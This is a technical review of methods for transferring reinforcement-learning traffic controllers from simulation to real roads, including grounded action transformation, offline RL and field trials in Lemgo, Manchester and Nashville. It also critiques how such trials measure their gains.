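Josiah Hanna and Peter Stone introduced grounded action transformation (GAT) for robots in 2017. If a real motor is weaker than its simulated copy, GAT sends the simulator a weaker command, which produces the movement that the full command produces on the robot. Similarly, a green light in the rain lets fewer cars through than the same green light in a simulator that assumes dry roads.

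Suppose simulated drivers lose 2 seconds when the light changes and then cross one every 2 seconds, while drivers on a wet street lose 2.5 seconds and cross one every 2.5 seconds. A 10-second green lets four cars through in the simulator and three on the street. With 12 cars waiting and nobody arriving, one step of training goes like this:

1. The policy observes 12 cars and chooses a 10-second green.
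2. A forward model, a neural network that learned from street records, predicts the queue that would follow on the street: 9 cars.
3. An inverse model, a second network that learned from simulator records, finds the action that takes the simulator from 12 cars to 9: an 8-second green.
4. The simulator runs the 8-second green.
5. The learning algorithm credits the result to the 10-second green that the policy chose.

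The policy learns that a 10-second green clears three cars, and that the whole queue needs 32.5 seconds of green rather than the 26 seconds it needs in the simulator. On the street, the policy's choices go to the signal unaltered because the drivers there are already slow.

In symbols, the two models are

ŝ′ = f(s, a)

â = h(s, ŝ′)

where s is the current state, a the policy's action, ŝ′ the predicted next state and â the "grounded" action that the simulator executes. The aim is to make the simulator's response to â as close as possible to the street's response to a. In practice researchers fit the two networks separately. The forward model minimises the squared error between predicted and recorded traffic, and the inverse model minimises a penalty for giving a low probability to the action that the simulator really executed. Training then alternates. The policy runs in both environments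 to produce records, the researchers refit both models, and the policy trains for a while on corrected actions.

### UGAT and PromptGAT

Da, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, applied GAT to a signal that chooses among eight phases. They point out that trial and error takes a policy into situations for which the two models have no records, where a correction may do more harm than good. Their version, UGAT, so estimates the uncertainty of each correction. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the simulator executes the corrected action, and otherwise it executes the policy's original action. The threshold is the average uncertainty over recent rounds of training, so it changes as the models improve.

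*Prompt to Transfer* (Da, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help make up for the shortage of street data, which is worst for unusual conditions such as heavy snow. The language model can supply general knowledge of how people drive in snow. For each lane, the paper's method, PromptGAT, prompts GPT-4 with the weather, road type and number of vehicles to estimate the average acceleration, braking, emergency braking and start-up delay. The forward model takes these four numbers as extra inputs.

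In both papers, the policies train in CityFlow, where average travel time is 111 seconds, and SUMO stands in for "the real world". Drivers in SUMO are slower. In the rain setting, they accelerate at 0.75 metres per second squared instead of 2.6 and wait an extra quarter of a second before starting. The table gives average travel time in SUMO, in seconds.

| SUMO setting | Direct transfer | Plain GAT | PromptGAT | UGAT |
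|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 159 | 156 | 155 | 145 |
| Heavy load | 177 | 181 | 174 | 165 |
| Rain | 206 | 214 | 198 | 183 |
| Snow | 332 | 319 | 310 | 284 |

UGAT, which rejects doubtful corrections, closes 19% to 30% of the gap to CityFlow's 111 seconds, while PromptGAT, which queries a language model about the weather, closes 4% to 10%. Plain GAT is worse than no correction in two of the four settings. The PromptGAT paper compares its method only with plain GAT and direct transfer, but both papers use the same settings and the same direct-transfer scores, so the columns are comparable.

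These differences may not be reliable. The PromptGAT paper reports a standard deviation of 55 to 109 seconds over five runs for the direct-transfer averages, while UGAT's lead over them is 13 to 48 seconds. A table in the UGAT paper reports a spread of only 7 seconds for the same light-load average, so the amount of noise is unclear.

The tests of UGAT's threshold are also puzzling. In the light-load setting, the gap was 48 seconds with no corrections, 45 with all of them and 33 with the moving threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.2, the strictest tested, left a gap of 69 seconds, which is worse than using no corrections or all of them. Either a partial set of corrections destabilises training, or results differ a lot between runs for other reasons.

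One likely reason for the modest gains is that these signals choose which phase to run, not how long a green lasts. In the rain example, giving the road a green takes the simulator from 12 cars to 8, and giving the other road the green leaves it at 12. No action leaves 9, so the inverse model would usually return the phase the policy had already chosen, and the error would remain. Drivers also lose time between junctions when they accelerate gently in snow, and no choice of phase can slow the simulated cars there. UGAT's state also includes the current phase, so the inverse model could recover the chosen phase from the predicted state and return it. Da and colleagues don't report how often the corrected phase differed from the original. In a later benchmark from the same research group, Al Rafi and colleagues found that plain GAT recovered almost none of the loss from changed driving.

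GPT-4's contribution is also hard to judge. Da and colleagues checked its answers against the driver settings they had chosen for SUMO, and both followed the same pattern across the four settings. But this compares two estimates of how people drive in snow, neither of them measured on a road. The policy also produced its target records in the SUMO setting where it was later tested, so the experiment doesn't cover weather with no records, which is the case that motivates the method.

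### Several junctions at once

When one junction releases a queue, the next one receives it, so a forward model for the second junction can't predict its traffic well without data on what the first is doing. One pair of models for the whole network would capture this, but 16 junctions with eight phases each have about 280 trillion combinations of actions. Separate models for each junction are easy to train but don't account for neighbouring junctions.

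*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents an intermediate approach called JL-GAT. Each junction has its own forward and inverse models, which also take as input the traffic and chosen phases of junctions within a set distance, up to four neighbours at a distance of one. The forward model predicts only the junction's own next state, because the neighbours' states depend on junctions further away.

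This creates a new problem, which Turnau and colleagues call the cascading invalidation effect. Suppose junction B's correction assumes that junction A will run the phase A chose. If the program corrects A in the same step, A releases different cars, and B's correction no longer fits the traffic it receives. The paper tests two ways to avoid this. One corrects alternate junctions, for example the first and third of three in one round of training and the middle one in the next. The other corrects each junction with probability 1/N, where N is the number of junctions.

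The policies again train in CityFlow, and SUMO represents the real street. The table gives average travel time in seconds, with the random version of JL-GAT in the last column.

| Network and weather | In CityFlow | Direct transfer | One model for all | Separate models | JL-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, rain | 121 | 310 | 298 | 277 | 263 |
| 3 junctions, snow | 121 | 473 | 473 | 463 | 456 |
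| 16 junctions, rain | 327 | 486 | 486 | 477 | 467 |
| 16 junctions, snow | 327 | 593 | 593 | 573 | 566 |

JL-GAT closes 25% of the gap in the first row and 5% to 12% in the others. On 16 junctions, separate models cut travel time by 9 seconds in rain and 20 seconds in snow. Adding information from neighbouring junctions cut it by a further 10 seconds in rain and 7 seconds in snow.

Turnau and colleagues chose which policies to report in a way that favours all the GAT methods. For direct transfer, they reported the policy that did best in CityFlow. The GAT methods start from that same policy, but for each trial they reported the epoch with the lowest travel time in SUMO, which almost guarantees a score at least as good. The single model for 16 junctions has exactly the direct-transfer score with a spread of zero, which suggests that no later epoch beat the starting point. A city could make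 the same choice on a street only by running the policy from every epoch in live traffic.

With three junctions in the rain, travel time rose from 261 seconds when the program corrected a fifth of the actions to 298 seconds when it corrected four-fifths. On 16 junctions, the 1/N rule leaves 15 of every 16 actions uncorrected, so the simulated traffic mostly behaves as it did before. Removing the neighbours' information from only one of the two models gave travel times of 288 to 310 seconds, compared with 277 seconds when neither model had it. The two models apparently need the same information about their surroundings.

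### Inferring the drivers' settings

The same street records can instead update the simulator's driver settings. Al Rafi and colleagues include a method of this kind, which estimates five of them: time headway, standstill gap, acceleration, braking and vehicle length. It follows Bayes' rule,

p(μ | x) ∝ p(x | μ) · p(μ)

where μ is a set of driver settings, x a summary of the recorded traffic, p(μ) how plausible the settings were beforehand and p(μ | x) how plausible they are given the records. A traffic simulator has no formula for p(x | μ), so the program runs it with many different settings and trains a neural network to work backwards from the traffic to the settings. Each training episode then draws its drivers from the current estimate, which the program updates after every new run in the target environment. In effect this is domain randomisation with a range that shifts as evidence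 comes in.

Parameter inference and GAT generalise differently to green lengths missing from the data. Records of a single green length fit several combinations of lost time and saturation flow, as in the earlier example of a 30-second green. Parameter inference trains the policy on each combination that fits, and it can simulate unrecorded green lengths. GAT's forward model is a neural network with no formula linking one green length to another, so its prediction for an unrecorded green is a guess.

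Inferred settings are also easier to check, since an engineer can compare a headway of 2.5 seconds with a video of the junction. But they can only capture effects that the car-following model includes. If a delivery van blocks one lane every morning, no combination of the five settings reproduces the blockage, whereas a forward model could learn that this lane clears slowly at 8 a.m. GAT also works with a simulator whose settings can't be changed.

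Both methods need a lot of interaction with the target environment. In the benchmark, each used 100 one-hour runs there while the policy was still in training. At two rush hours per working day, 100 hours would take ten weeks.

### Learning from signal logs without a simulator

Offline RL involves no trial and error. The algorithm has to find a better policy using only a fixed set of records, each containing a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation.

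*A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes what a well-equipped junction in China records. Cameras on the signal arms count the vehicles within about 150 metres of the stop line and total the flow in each lane every five minutes, and the controller stores the timing plan of each cycle. The logs contain neither queue lengths nor delays, so they have no reward. They are also small, with about 8,600 samples a month at one every five minutes.

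To recover a reward, Li and colleagues model each lane's queue during a cycle. If cars arrive at a steady 0.2 a second during a 45-second red, nine are waiting when the light changes. If they then leave at 0.5 a second while others keep arriving, the queue takes 30 seconds to clear, and the total delay is the area of a triangle:

½ × 9 × (45 + 30) = about 338 vehicle-seconds

The average delay is 19 seconds for each of the 18 cars in a 90-second cycle. The arrival and discharge rates are unknown, so the method searches for the values that best reproduce the camera counts. It also allows for queues that extend beyond the camera's range. The estimates closely matched the true delays in a simulated junction, but the model assumes steady arrivals within each cycle, which is one of the simplifications that street data should remove.

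The second difficulty is that logs show only what the old controller did. Ordinary Q-learning builds each estimate on the highest Q-value available in the next situation. If the logs contain no 60-second greens, the value of a 60-second green is a guess, and taking the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. An online learner would try the long green and discover the mistake. An offline learner never does, and the error spreads into its other estimates. Conservative Q-learning, one common remedy, adds a penalty to the training loss:

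penalty = α × (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

This lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues go further and estimate values only for actions that appear in the data. Their complete method, D2TSC, sets the cycle length and each phase's share of green every five minutes, so it doesn't react to individual cars.

They tested it on a 17-lane junction in Zhuzhou, China, using seven days of real records from June 2023. The table gives total delay as a percentage of the delay under the junction's fixed plan.

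| Controller | Delay, fixed plan = 100 |
|---|---|
| DemoLight, an online RL method, trained on the fixed records | 134 |
| Fixed plan | 100 |
| Copying the recorded decisions | 74.5 |
| The adaptive controller in use at the junction | 73.7 |
| Three other offline RL methods | 73.2–73.6 |
| D2TSC | 72.3 |

D2TSC had 28% less delay than the fixed plan but only 2% less than the adaptive controller, which traffic engineers had tuned. Copying the recorded decisions came within 1% of the adaptive controller. This is roughly what to expect from a method that stays close to its data. Such a method learns a good policy from good records and improves on it slightly. The online method, which has no protection against unrecorded actions, did worse than the fixed plan.

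Li and colleagues' test depends on a simulator throughout, although they call the framework simulator-free. They trained a copying policy on the seven days of real data, ran it in a SUMO model of the junction to generate 100 days of records, and trained D2TSC on those records. They then tested D2TSC in the same SUMO model. The street data shaped the simulator and the copying policy, but there was no simulation-to-reality gap between D2TSC's training and its test.

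Other offline studies use generated logs too. In *OffLight*, Bokade and Jin (2024) start from the fact that a city's records mix several control strategies. They estimate the policy behind each record and weight the record by

w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old one

Each record's weight is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old controller's. If the old controller chose north–south 80% of the time and the new policy would choose it 40% of the time, a north–south record counts half. If the figures for east–west are 20% and 60%, an east–west record counts three times. Guo (2019) proposed the same kind of weighting in a master's thesis for updating a street policy from simulated runs, but left the implementation to future work. For many junctions acting together, the exact weight is the product of the junctions'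 separate ratios. Across 196 junctions with a ratio of 1.1 each, that product is over 100 million, so Bokade and Jin average the ratios instead.

With this weighting, and extra weight for episodes that went well, average travel time was up to 7.8% lower than with the same offline algorithms alone, with the largest improvement on a 196-junction model of Manhattan. However, the logs came from simulated runs of six controllers, each run for 100 hours at each of three demand levels, and one of the six chose phases at random. Random signals provide the variety that offline learning needs, but no city would run them. If the old controller never took an action, the logs contain no record of it to weight.

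*Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also generates its signal data in CityFlow. Its basic set comes from a fixed-time controller, chosen to be closer to real conditions, and its better sets come from an improved max pressure rule and a trained RL controller. *DataLight* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an offline learner vehicle speeds and positions by road segment. Li and colleagues object that such detailed readings, and the exact rewards that go with them, are available only in a simulator. With the coarser Zhuzhou inputs, DataLight was one of the three offline methods to come within 1% of the adaptive controller.

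### What the old plan leaves out of the records

GAT, parameter inference and offline RL all depend on traffic data recorded under an earlier controller. Suppose a fixed plan gives a road 40 seconds of green in the morning peak and 25 seconds at night. The logs then contain long greens only with heavy traffic and short greens only with light traffic. A model fitted carelessly to them would represent long greens as a cause of long queues. Even a careful fit would have no data on a 25-second green at rush hour. Adaptive signals vary green times more, but they also lengthen a green when the queue is long, so short greens with long queues remain rare.

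A new policy makes the data shortage worse because it changes the traffic as well as the signal. If it switches the signal every 10 seconds, queues will be shorter and more frequent than any in the logs, and cars will reach the next junction in smaller groups. Da and colleagues suggest that GAT's street data could come from existing logs, which would avoid experimenting on drivers. But UGAT's rejection rule would then discard corrections mostly where the new policy departs furthest from the old plan, so the policy would train on the uncorrected simulator in the situations where a correction would help most.

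Errors in the records cause a different problem, because GAT adjusts the simulator to match them. If a camera misses one car in ten, a green that cuts a queue from 20 cars to 10 is logged as cutting it from 18 to 9, so the forward model learns that the green clears nine cars. The simulator's own counts are exact, so GAT then slows the simulated drivers by a tenth. The UGAT, PromptGAT and JL-GAT experiments can't reveal this problem, because SUMO gives the forward model exact counts.

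A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome, which adds another distortion. If eight cars arrive together in half of all intervals and none arrive in the rest, the best prediction by this measure is four cars every time, which never happens. The correction therefore tends to push the simulator towards smooth arrivals. Researchers in robotics have extended GAT to model this randomness, but the three versions for traffic signals use plain squared error.

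A city could make its logs more informative by randomly varying the existing plan, for example by adding or removing five seconds of green within the legal limits. Drivers would hardly notice, and engineers could begin to separate the effect of a longer green from the effect of heavier traffic. The logs would still contain no data on a policy that changes phase every 10 seconds.

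## What has happened when learned controllers ran on real roads?

VivaCity, a British maker of traffic sensors, installed its first AI-controlled junction on the ring road between Manchester and Salford in January 2020, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. VivaCity describes the method as reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' statement in July 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed an RL signal controller was therefore already out of date. Müller and Sabatelli repeated the claim a year later, citing an earlier source.

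Chen and colleagues understandably missed VivaCity's results, because they searched Google Scholar and VivaCity announced the results in trade magazines and at an industry symposium. Müller and Sabatelli's statement is harder to explain, because Müller had led a project that put an RL policy in charge of a real junction in Lemgo the year before. Perhaps they meant something stricter by "deployed", such as a city permanently handing a signal over to a learned policy. The claim holds up better in that sense, since the Lemgo and VivaCity projects were trials. As late as March 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues wrote that several challenges remain before RL signal control is ready for the field.

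### One junction in Lemgo

The Lemgo project, KI4LSA, ran for 30 months until August 2022 with about €1.2 million from the German transport ministry. The original plan covered a street with ten signals. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's press release *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), upgrading a junction took so much initial work that the team completed only one.

The policy trained in LemgoRL, the simulator with realistic signal rules. Its reward was the negative of a weighted sum of vehicle and pedestrian travel times. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a talk about the field experience, lists the equipment required to run it on the street, including cameras on the signal masts, radar sensors and a small computer in the roadside cabinet. The team trained a detector on about 6,400 daytime images to distinguish cars, trucks, buses and two-wheelers.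 They could not run network cables to the masts, so the cameras sent their data over Wi-Fi. The 60 GHz link had outages, and the 5 GHz link was steadier.

As in the simulator, a safety layer between the policy and the lights enforced the traffic rules, and action masking ruled out irritating phase changes.

Müller compared the learned controller with the conventional one in nine pairs of periods, each one to several hours long, and chose the periods so that traffic volumes were very similar. Travel time was about 10% shorter on average under the learned controller. The cameras measure travel time only within their field of view, which leaves out cars queueing further back, so Müller also looked at Google's data from moving vehicles for 300 metres in each direction. He found a reduction there too, but gives no figure.

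Nine comparisons is a small sample, and Müller doesn't report how much the results varied. If their standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Matching the periods by traffic volume removes a major source of error, but Müller doesn't state whether the team chose the periods before looking at the travel times, or when an engineer had last retimed the conventional program.

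Simulations before the trial had predicted 10% to 15% better traffic flow (Mahoney, 2022, *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled*), so the street result is at the lower end of the forecast. That is encouraging, but "traffic flow" may not mean travel time, and the simulated policy may not be the one that later ran on the street. Müller also presents domain randomisation and meta-learning as ways to bridge the gap but does not state whether the street policy was trained with either, so the trial does not test either method.

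The project's environmental figures all come from simulation. Müller reports 10% to 20% lower emissions, and the press release reports up to 20% fewer stops.

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), written after workshops with five other municipalities, concludes that another town could reuse the vehicle detector but not the policy. The junction's layout affected training so strongly that the team expects to train a new policy for every junction, starting with a traffic count and a new SUMO model. If traffic changes later, the team's only advice is to repeat the training. They also found that the controller's benefit shrinks as a junction nears capacity, and that licensing authorities were not prepared to assess such a controller.

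The institute's next project, on linked junctions in Bremerhaven, returned to simulation. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes a plan to train and evaluate the controller in a realistic simulation.

### Greater Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity worked with Transport for Greater Manchester and the simulation company Immense, and the UK's innovation agency provided part of the funding. Traffic Technology Today reported a plan to reach 20 junctions by the end of 2021. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a council-led programme, later reported trials at 15 junctions over four years. VivaCity reports in its own Future Transport News article, *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, that it controlled five junctions on one corridor at once. Its staff built a calibrated simulation of each site and set up alerts for system faults and poor performance so that the controllers could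 run for long periods without constant monitoring.

The trials are best known for a 23% cut in journey times, but sources describe that figure differently. In its article, VivaCity calls it the average reduction through a junction, while Connecting Cambridgeshire attributes it to one junction in Salford in 2021. An extract from a VivaCity conference paper, in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, reports improvements of up to 30% on existing systems. VivaCity's article doesn't state how long the comparison lasted or what kind of control was replaced, and the company acknowledged that it had done the assessment itself and still hoped for an independent one.

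If the 23% does come from the best of 15 junctions, chance may explain part of it. Even if the controller made no difference anywhere, and each junction's measured change had a random error of 10 percentage points, the best of the 15 would show a reduction of about 17% on average. Simulation optimisation bias arises in the same way, from picking the best of several policies rather than junctions.

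The Cambridge pilot had a stronger baseline, because engineers had recalibrated the MOVA system it was compared with. VivaCity's chief executive said that journey times for motor traffic were similar under the two systems, and presented better detection of pedestrians and cyclists as the main benefit. The journey-time claim is fairly credible, since a vendor has little reason to understate its product's performance. In Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues' simulations, the best learned controllers clearly outperformed a version of MOVA that had not been fine-tuned. The junctions and controllers were different, so the Cambridge pilot doesn't refute that result, but it suggests that proper recalibration can remove much of such a lead.

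### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The fullest published record of a learned traffic controller on a public road comes from a motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. On 8 March 2024, an RL policy began setting the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of the road. It made about 34 million decisions in its first six months.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained a policy in the commercial simulator TransModeler, on a seven-mile stretch with eight gantries. They then transferred it directly to the real road, using the same policy at every gantry. The policy's inputs are the traffic speed and occupancy at the gantry's own sensor and at the next sensor upstream, along with the limit chosen at the next gantry downstream. Every 30 seconds it selects a limit of 30, 40,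 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour.

Four safeguards act on that choice before drivers see it:

1. A mask removes any limit more than 10 miles an hour above the next gantry's, so drivers approaching a queue pass signs reading 60, 50, 40 and 30.
2. A speed-matching rule keeps the sign close to the actual speed of traffic. If the policy picks 30 while traffic is moving at 43 and the next sign shows 50, the sign displays 50.
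3. A cap enforces the legal maximum, which is lower than 70 on some stretches.
4. A final check removes isolated jumps. A sequence of 30, 60 and 50 becomes 30, 50 and 50.

The traffic management centre required the speed-matching rule so that staff could easily explain the signs to drivers. The rule also excludes more ambitious ways of dissolving stop-and-go waves, so the deployment left out some of what RL might have contributed.

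In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, a longer study of the same system, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often the policy's choice after masking reached the sign unchanged.

| Gantries and hours | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hour | 93.0% | 86.5% |

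The paper's headline result is 98% compliance with the operator's rules, but traffic is light for much of the day, when 70 is plainly the right answer and a sign stuck on 70 would also pass the checks. At the eastbound peak, when the choice matters most, the safeguards changed about one of the policy's decisions in seven. These percentages are weak evidence of whether the policy helped drivers.

In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also measure the gap directly, which is rare. They compared readings from ten simulation runs and ten real days using Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, one would have to shift the readings in one set to match the other. The simulated runs were nearly identical to each other, the real days varied, and the simulated runs differed from the real days by more than the real days differed from each other. They call the policy robust because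 it kept control most of the time despite this mismatch, but that conclusion relies on the same override percentages.

The comparison with the rule-based algorithm that the policy replaced is better evidence. The learned policy correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement, and reacted to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Zhang and colleagues also report that the crash rate fell by 26% and the rate of secondary crashes by 50%. These figures compare years with and without variable speed limits, so they include the effect of the signs as well as the learned policy. A Belgian study that the 2024 paper cites found 18% fewer injury crashes after a motorway got variable limits, and most such systems run on simple rules.

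Transfer was probably easier for these signs than it would be for a traffic signal. In training, Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers obey the signs. If traffic hardly responds to a sign, errors in how simulated drivers respond do little harm, and the policy mostly has to detect congestion. A traffic signal, however, controls which queue moves, so every choice changes what the controller observes next.

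The same difference affects testing. For about two months before launch, the Nashville policy ran on live sensor data without controlling any signs. Engineers could run a signal policy the same way and learn whether it requests sensible phases. They would not learn how long queues would get under its control, because another controller would be running the signals.

### A hundred cars on the same road

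In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the test ran during the morning rush hour on five days, with controllers based on mathematical models as well as AI. Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirm that RL controllers were among them. The cars had level 2 automation, so a human driver had to supervise at all times and was the main safeguard.

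*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an RL controller for this stretch that was trained on recorded vehicle paths, which avoids calibrating a full traffic simulator. The paper's predicted fuel savings of over 15% in large stop-and-go waves are numerical results, not measurements from those five mornings. The test does show that an RL policy can drive real cars in dense traffic under supervision.

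There is also a little physical evidence for randomised training. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which miniature cars took 5% less time to get through a roundabout under a policy trained with random noise in its readings and actions than under one trained without noise.

### Forecasts and outcomes side by side

In the table, a dash means that the accounts described above contain no figure.

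| Trial | Added for the road | Simulated forecast | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemgo signal | Cameras, radar, on-site computer, safety layer | 10–15% better traffic flow | About 10% shorter travel time |
| Salford signal | Sensors, fault and performance alerts | – | 23% shorter journeys |
| Nashville speed limits | Mask and three safety rules | Better mobility than the old algorithm | Better warnings, faster reactions |
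| Nashville cars | Supervising drivers | Over 15% less fuel in large waves | – |

Lemgo is the only case where the forecast and the result cover roughly the same quantity. In Nashville, the simulations predicted smoother and faster traffic, while the road evaluation measured warnings, reaction times and crashes. The Nashville forecast may have been right, but nobody has published the comparison needed to check it.

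The learned policies in Lemgo and on the Nashville gantries ran in real traffic without further training there, but engineers had to build the sensing and safety rules around them. Neither team used street data to correct the simulator in the ways described in the previous section.

### Signals that cities call AI

Some newer systems have larger reported gains than the Lemgo system, but their descriptions don't mention RL. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time in traffic at the busiest junction in Marin County, where the controller went live in August 2025. The system tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates traffic from their current positions up to ten times a second, and selects the best of a set of permitted signal plans.

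The San Anselmo controller uses planning, not RL as the department describes it. It tries out actions in a live simulation before acting, whereas an RL controller learns by trial and error beforehand and follows a finished policy on the street. The San Anselmo controller also depends on a simulator, but it restarts its simulation from real positions many times a second, so errors have little time to build up.

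The 30% saving is hard to interpret because the department doesn't say what period it covers or how the signals were timed before. It puts the saving at a combined 91 hours, which implies about 300 hours in traffic without the system. At one minute per vehicle, that is about 18,000 vehicles, perhaps a single day's traffic at a busy junction.

Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes a system that has run at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June. Five software agents diagnose congestion, generate new timings and send them to the signals, with a full inspection every 15 to 20 minutes. Delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15% on average. On Chaoyang Road, off-peak drivers who pass 58 signals on a round trip now stop seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19, a drop of about 60%. The article also reports that stops on arterial roads fell by 25.2%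 after green waves were introduced, but its headline uses the larger reduction on Chaoyang Road.

Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) covers 19 junctions in the Haidian district, where a large AI model generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. At 13 of the junctions, speeds rose by about 21%, which corresponds to about 17% less driving time. The newspaper describes conventional signals as using the same timing 24 hours a day. If that was true of these junctions, the gains are relative to the weakest kind of baseline. Neither article mentions RL or explains how the operators measured the gains, so they report improvements under systems called AI but don't show whether learned policies transfer.

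### How a before-and-after figure goes wrong

Most of these results compare a period with the new controller to an earlier period without it, so the measured change also includes the effect of anything else that changed, most obviously demand. The lane in the Webster example carries 648 vehicles an hour and uses 90% of its capacity, which gives a delay of 48 seconds by the formula, before its small correction. If traffic falls by 10% because the schools are on holiday, the delay drops to 35 seconds. That 28% reduction, with no change to the signal, is about as large as the San Anselmo and Salford results.

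*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that faced this problem with another non-RL controller, at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Traffic demand there was still changing in June 2021, so the team compared the test only with the weeks immediately before and after. That limits the effect of changing demand, but the controller ran for only two hours on each of four days. City engineers watched the junctions on video throughout, and the team restored the old timing afterwards.

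A comparison junction helps with drift. Suppose delay at the new controller's junction falls from 60 to 48 seconds, while at a similar junction with unchanged signals it falls from 50 to 45. The estimated effect is

(48 − 60) − (45 − 50) = −7 seconds

instead of −12. The calculation assumes that both junctions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which fails if the new controller pushes traffic towards the comparison junction.

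Rerouting can also make travel time appear to fall when the total hasn't changed. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour each take 60 seconds to get through a junction. After the change, 900 of them take 50 seconds, and the other 100 avoid the junction and take 150 seconds on side streets. A sensor at the junction shows a 17% drop in travel time, but the total for all 1,000 drivers is still 60,000 seconds.

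The choice of site also biases the results, because cities tend to install new equipment where traffic has recently been bad, and part of a bad spell is usually bad luck that would have passed anyway. Old timings matter too. The municipalities that worked with the Lemgo team confirmed that signal programs fit the traffic less well over the years, and some of their installations were up to 29 years old. Replacing such a program with almost anything recent should help, as the Cambridge result suggests from the opposite case.

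Field trials often measure a controller's performance with the system's own sensors. If the cameras miss cars at the back of a queue, a controller that lets queues grow beyond their view will score better than it should. Müller's check against Google's data was a sensible precaution against this, though it would be more useful if the result were given as a number.

### Alternating controllers by day

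A fairer trial would switch between the two controllers many times at the same junctions, so that season, weather and roadworks affect both about equally. It could run like this:

1. Engineers retime the existing signals for current traffic before the trial starts.
2. The researchers pre-register the trial, which means publishing the measures, the dates and the method of analysis before any data exist. They include the simulator's forecast for the exact policy that will run.
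3. They pair each day with the same weekday of the following week, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the learned controller. The switch happens at night, when there are no queues to carry over.
4. Sensors that neither controller uses record travel times on the surrounding streets as well as at the junctions.
5. Days on which the learned controller fails and hands over to the fallback plan still count as its days.

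Without the fifth rule, a controller that drops out whenever traffic gets difficult would look excellent. The main measure should be total travel time for everyone who wanted to pass, reported alongside the longest waits and pedestrian waiting times.

The number of pairs of days this takes is roughly

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where δ is the effect the researchers want to detect, σ the standard deviation of the difference between two paired days, and 2.8 the factor that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If delay varies by 10% from day to day, σ is about 14%. Detecting a 10% improvement then takes about 16 pairs, or six and a half working weeks. A 5% improvement takes about 62 pairs, which is nearly half a year.

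None of the trials above used this design. Lemgo's nine matched comparisons come closest, and they included periods as short as an hour.

A trial that alternates controllers daily would miss the extra traffic that a permanently faster road attracts, because drivers have no reason to change their route when the controller keeps changing. If the alternating phase shows a gain, the learned controller could then run continuously for a few months, with traffic also counted on parallel streets. Crashes at a single junction are too rare to measure a safety effect in either phase, so evidence on safety would have to come from many junctions over several years.
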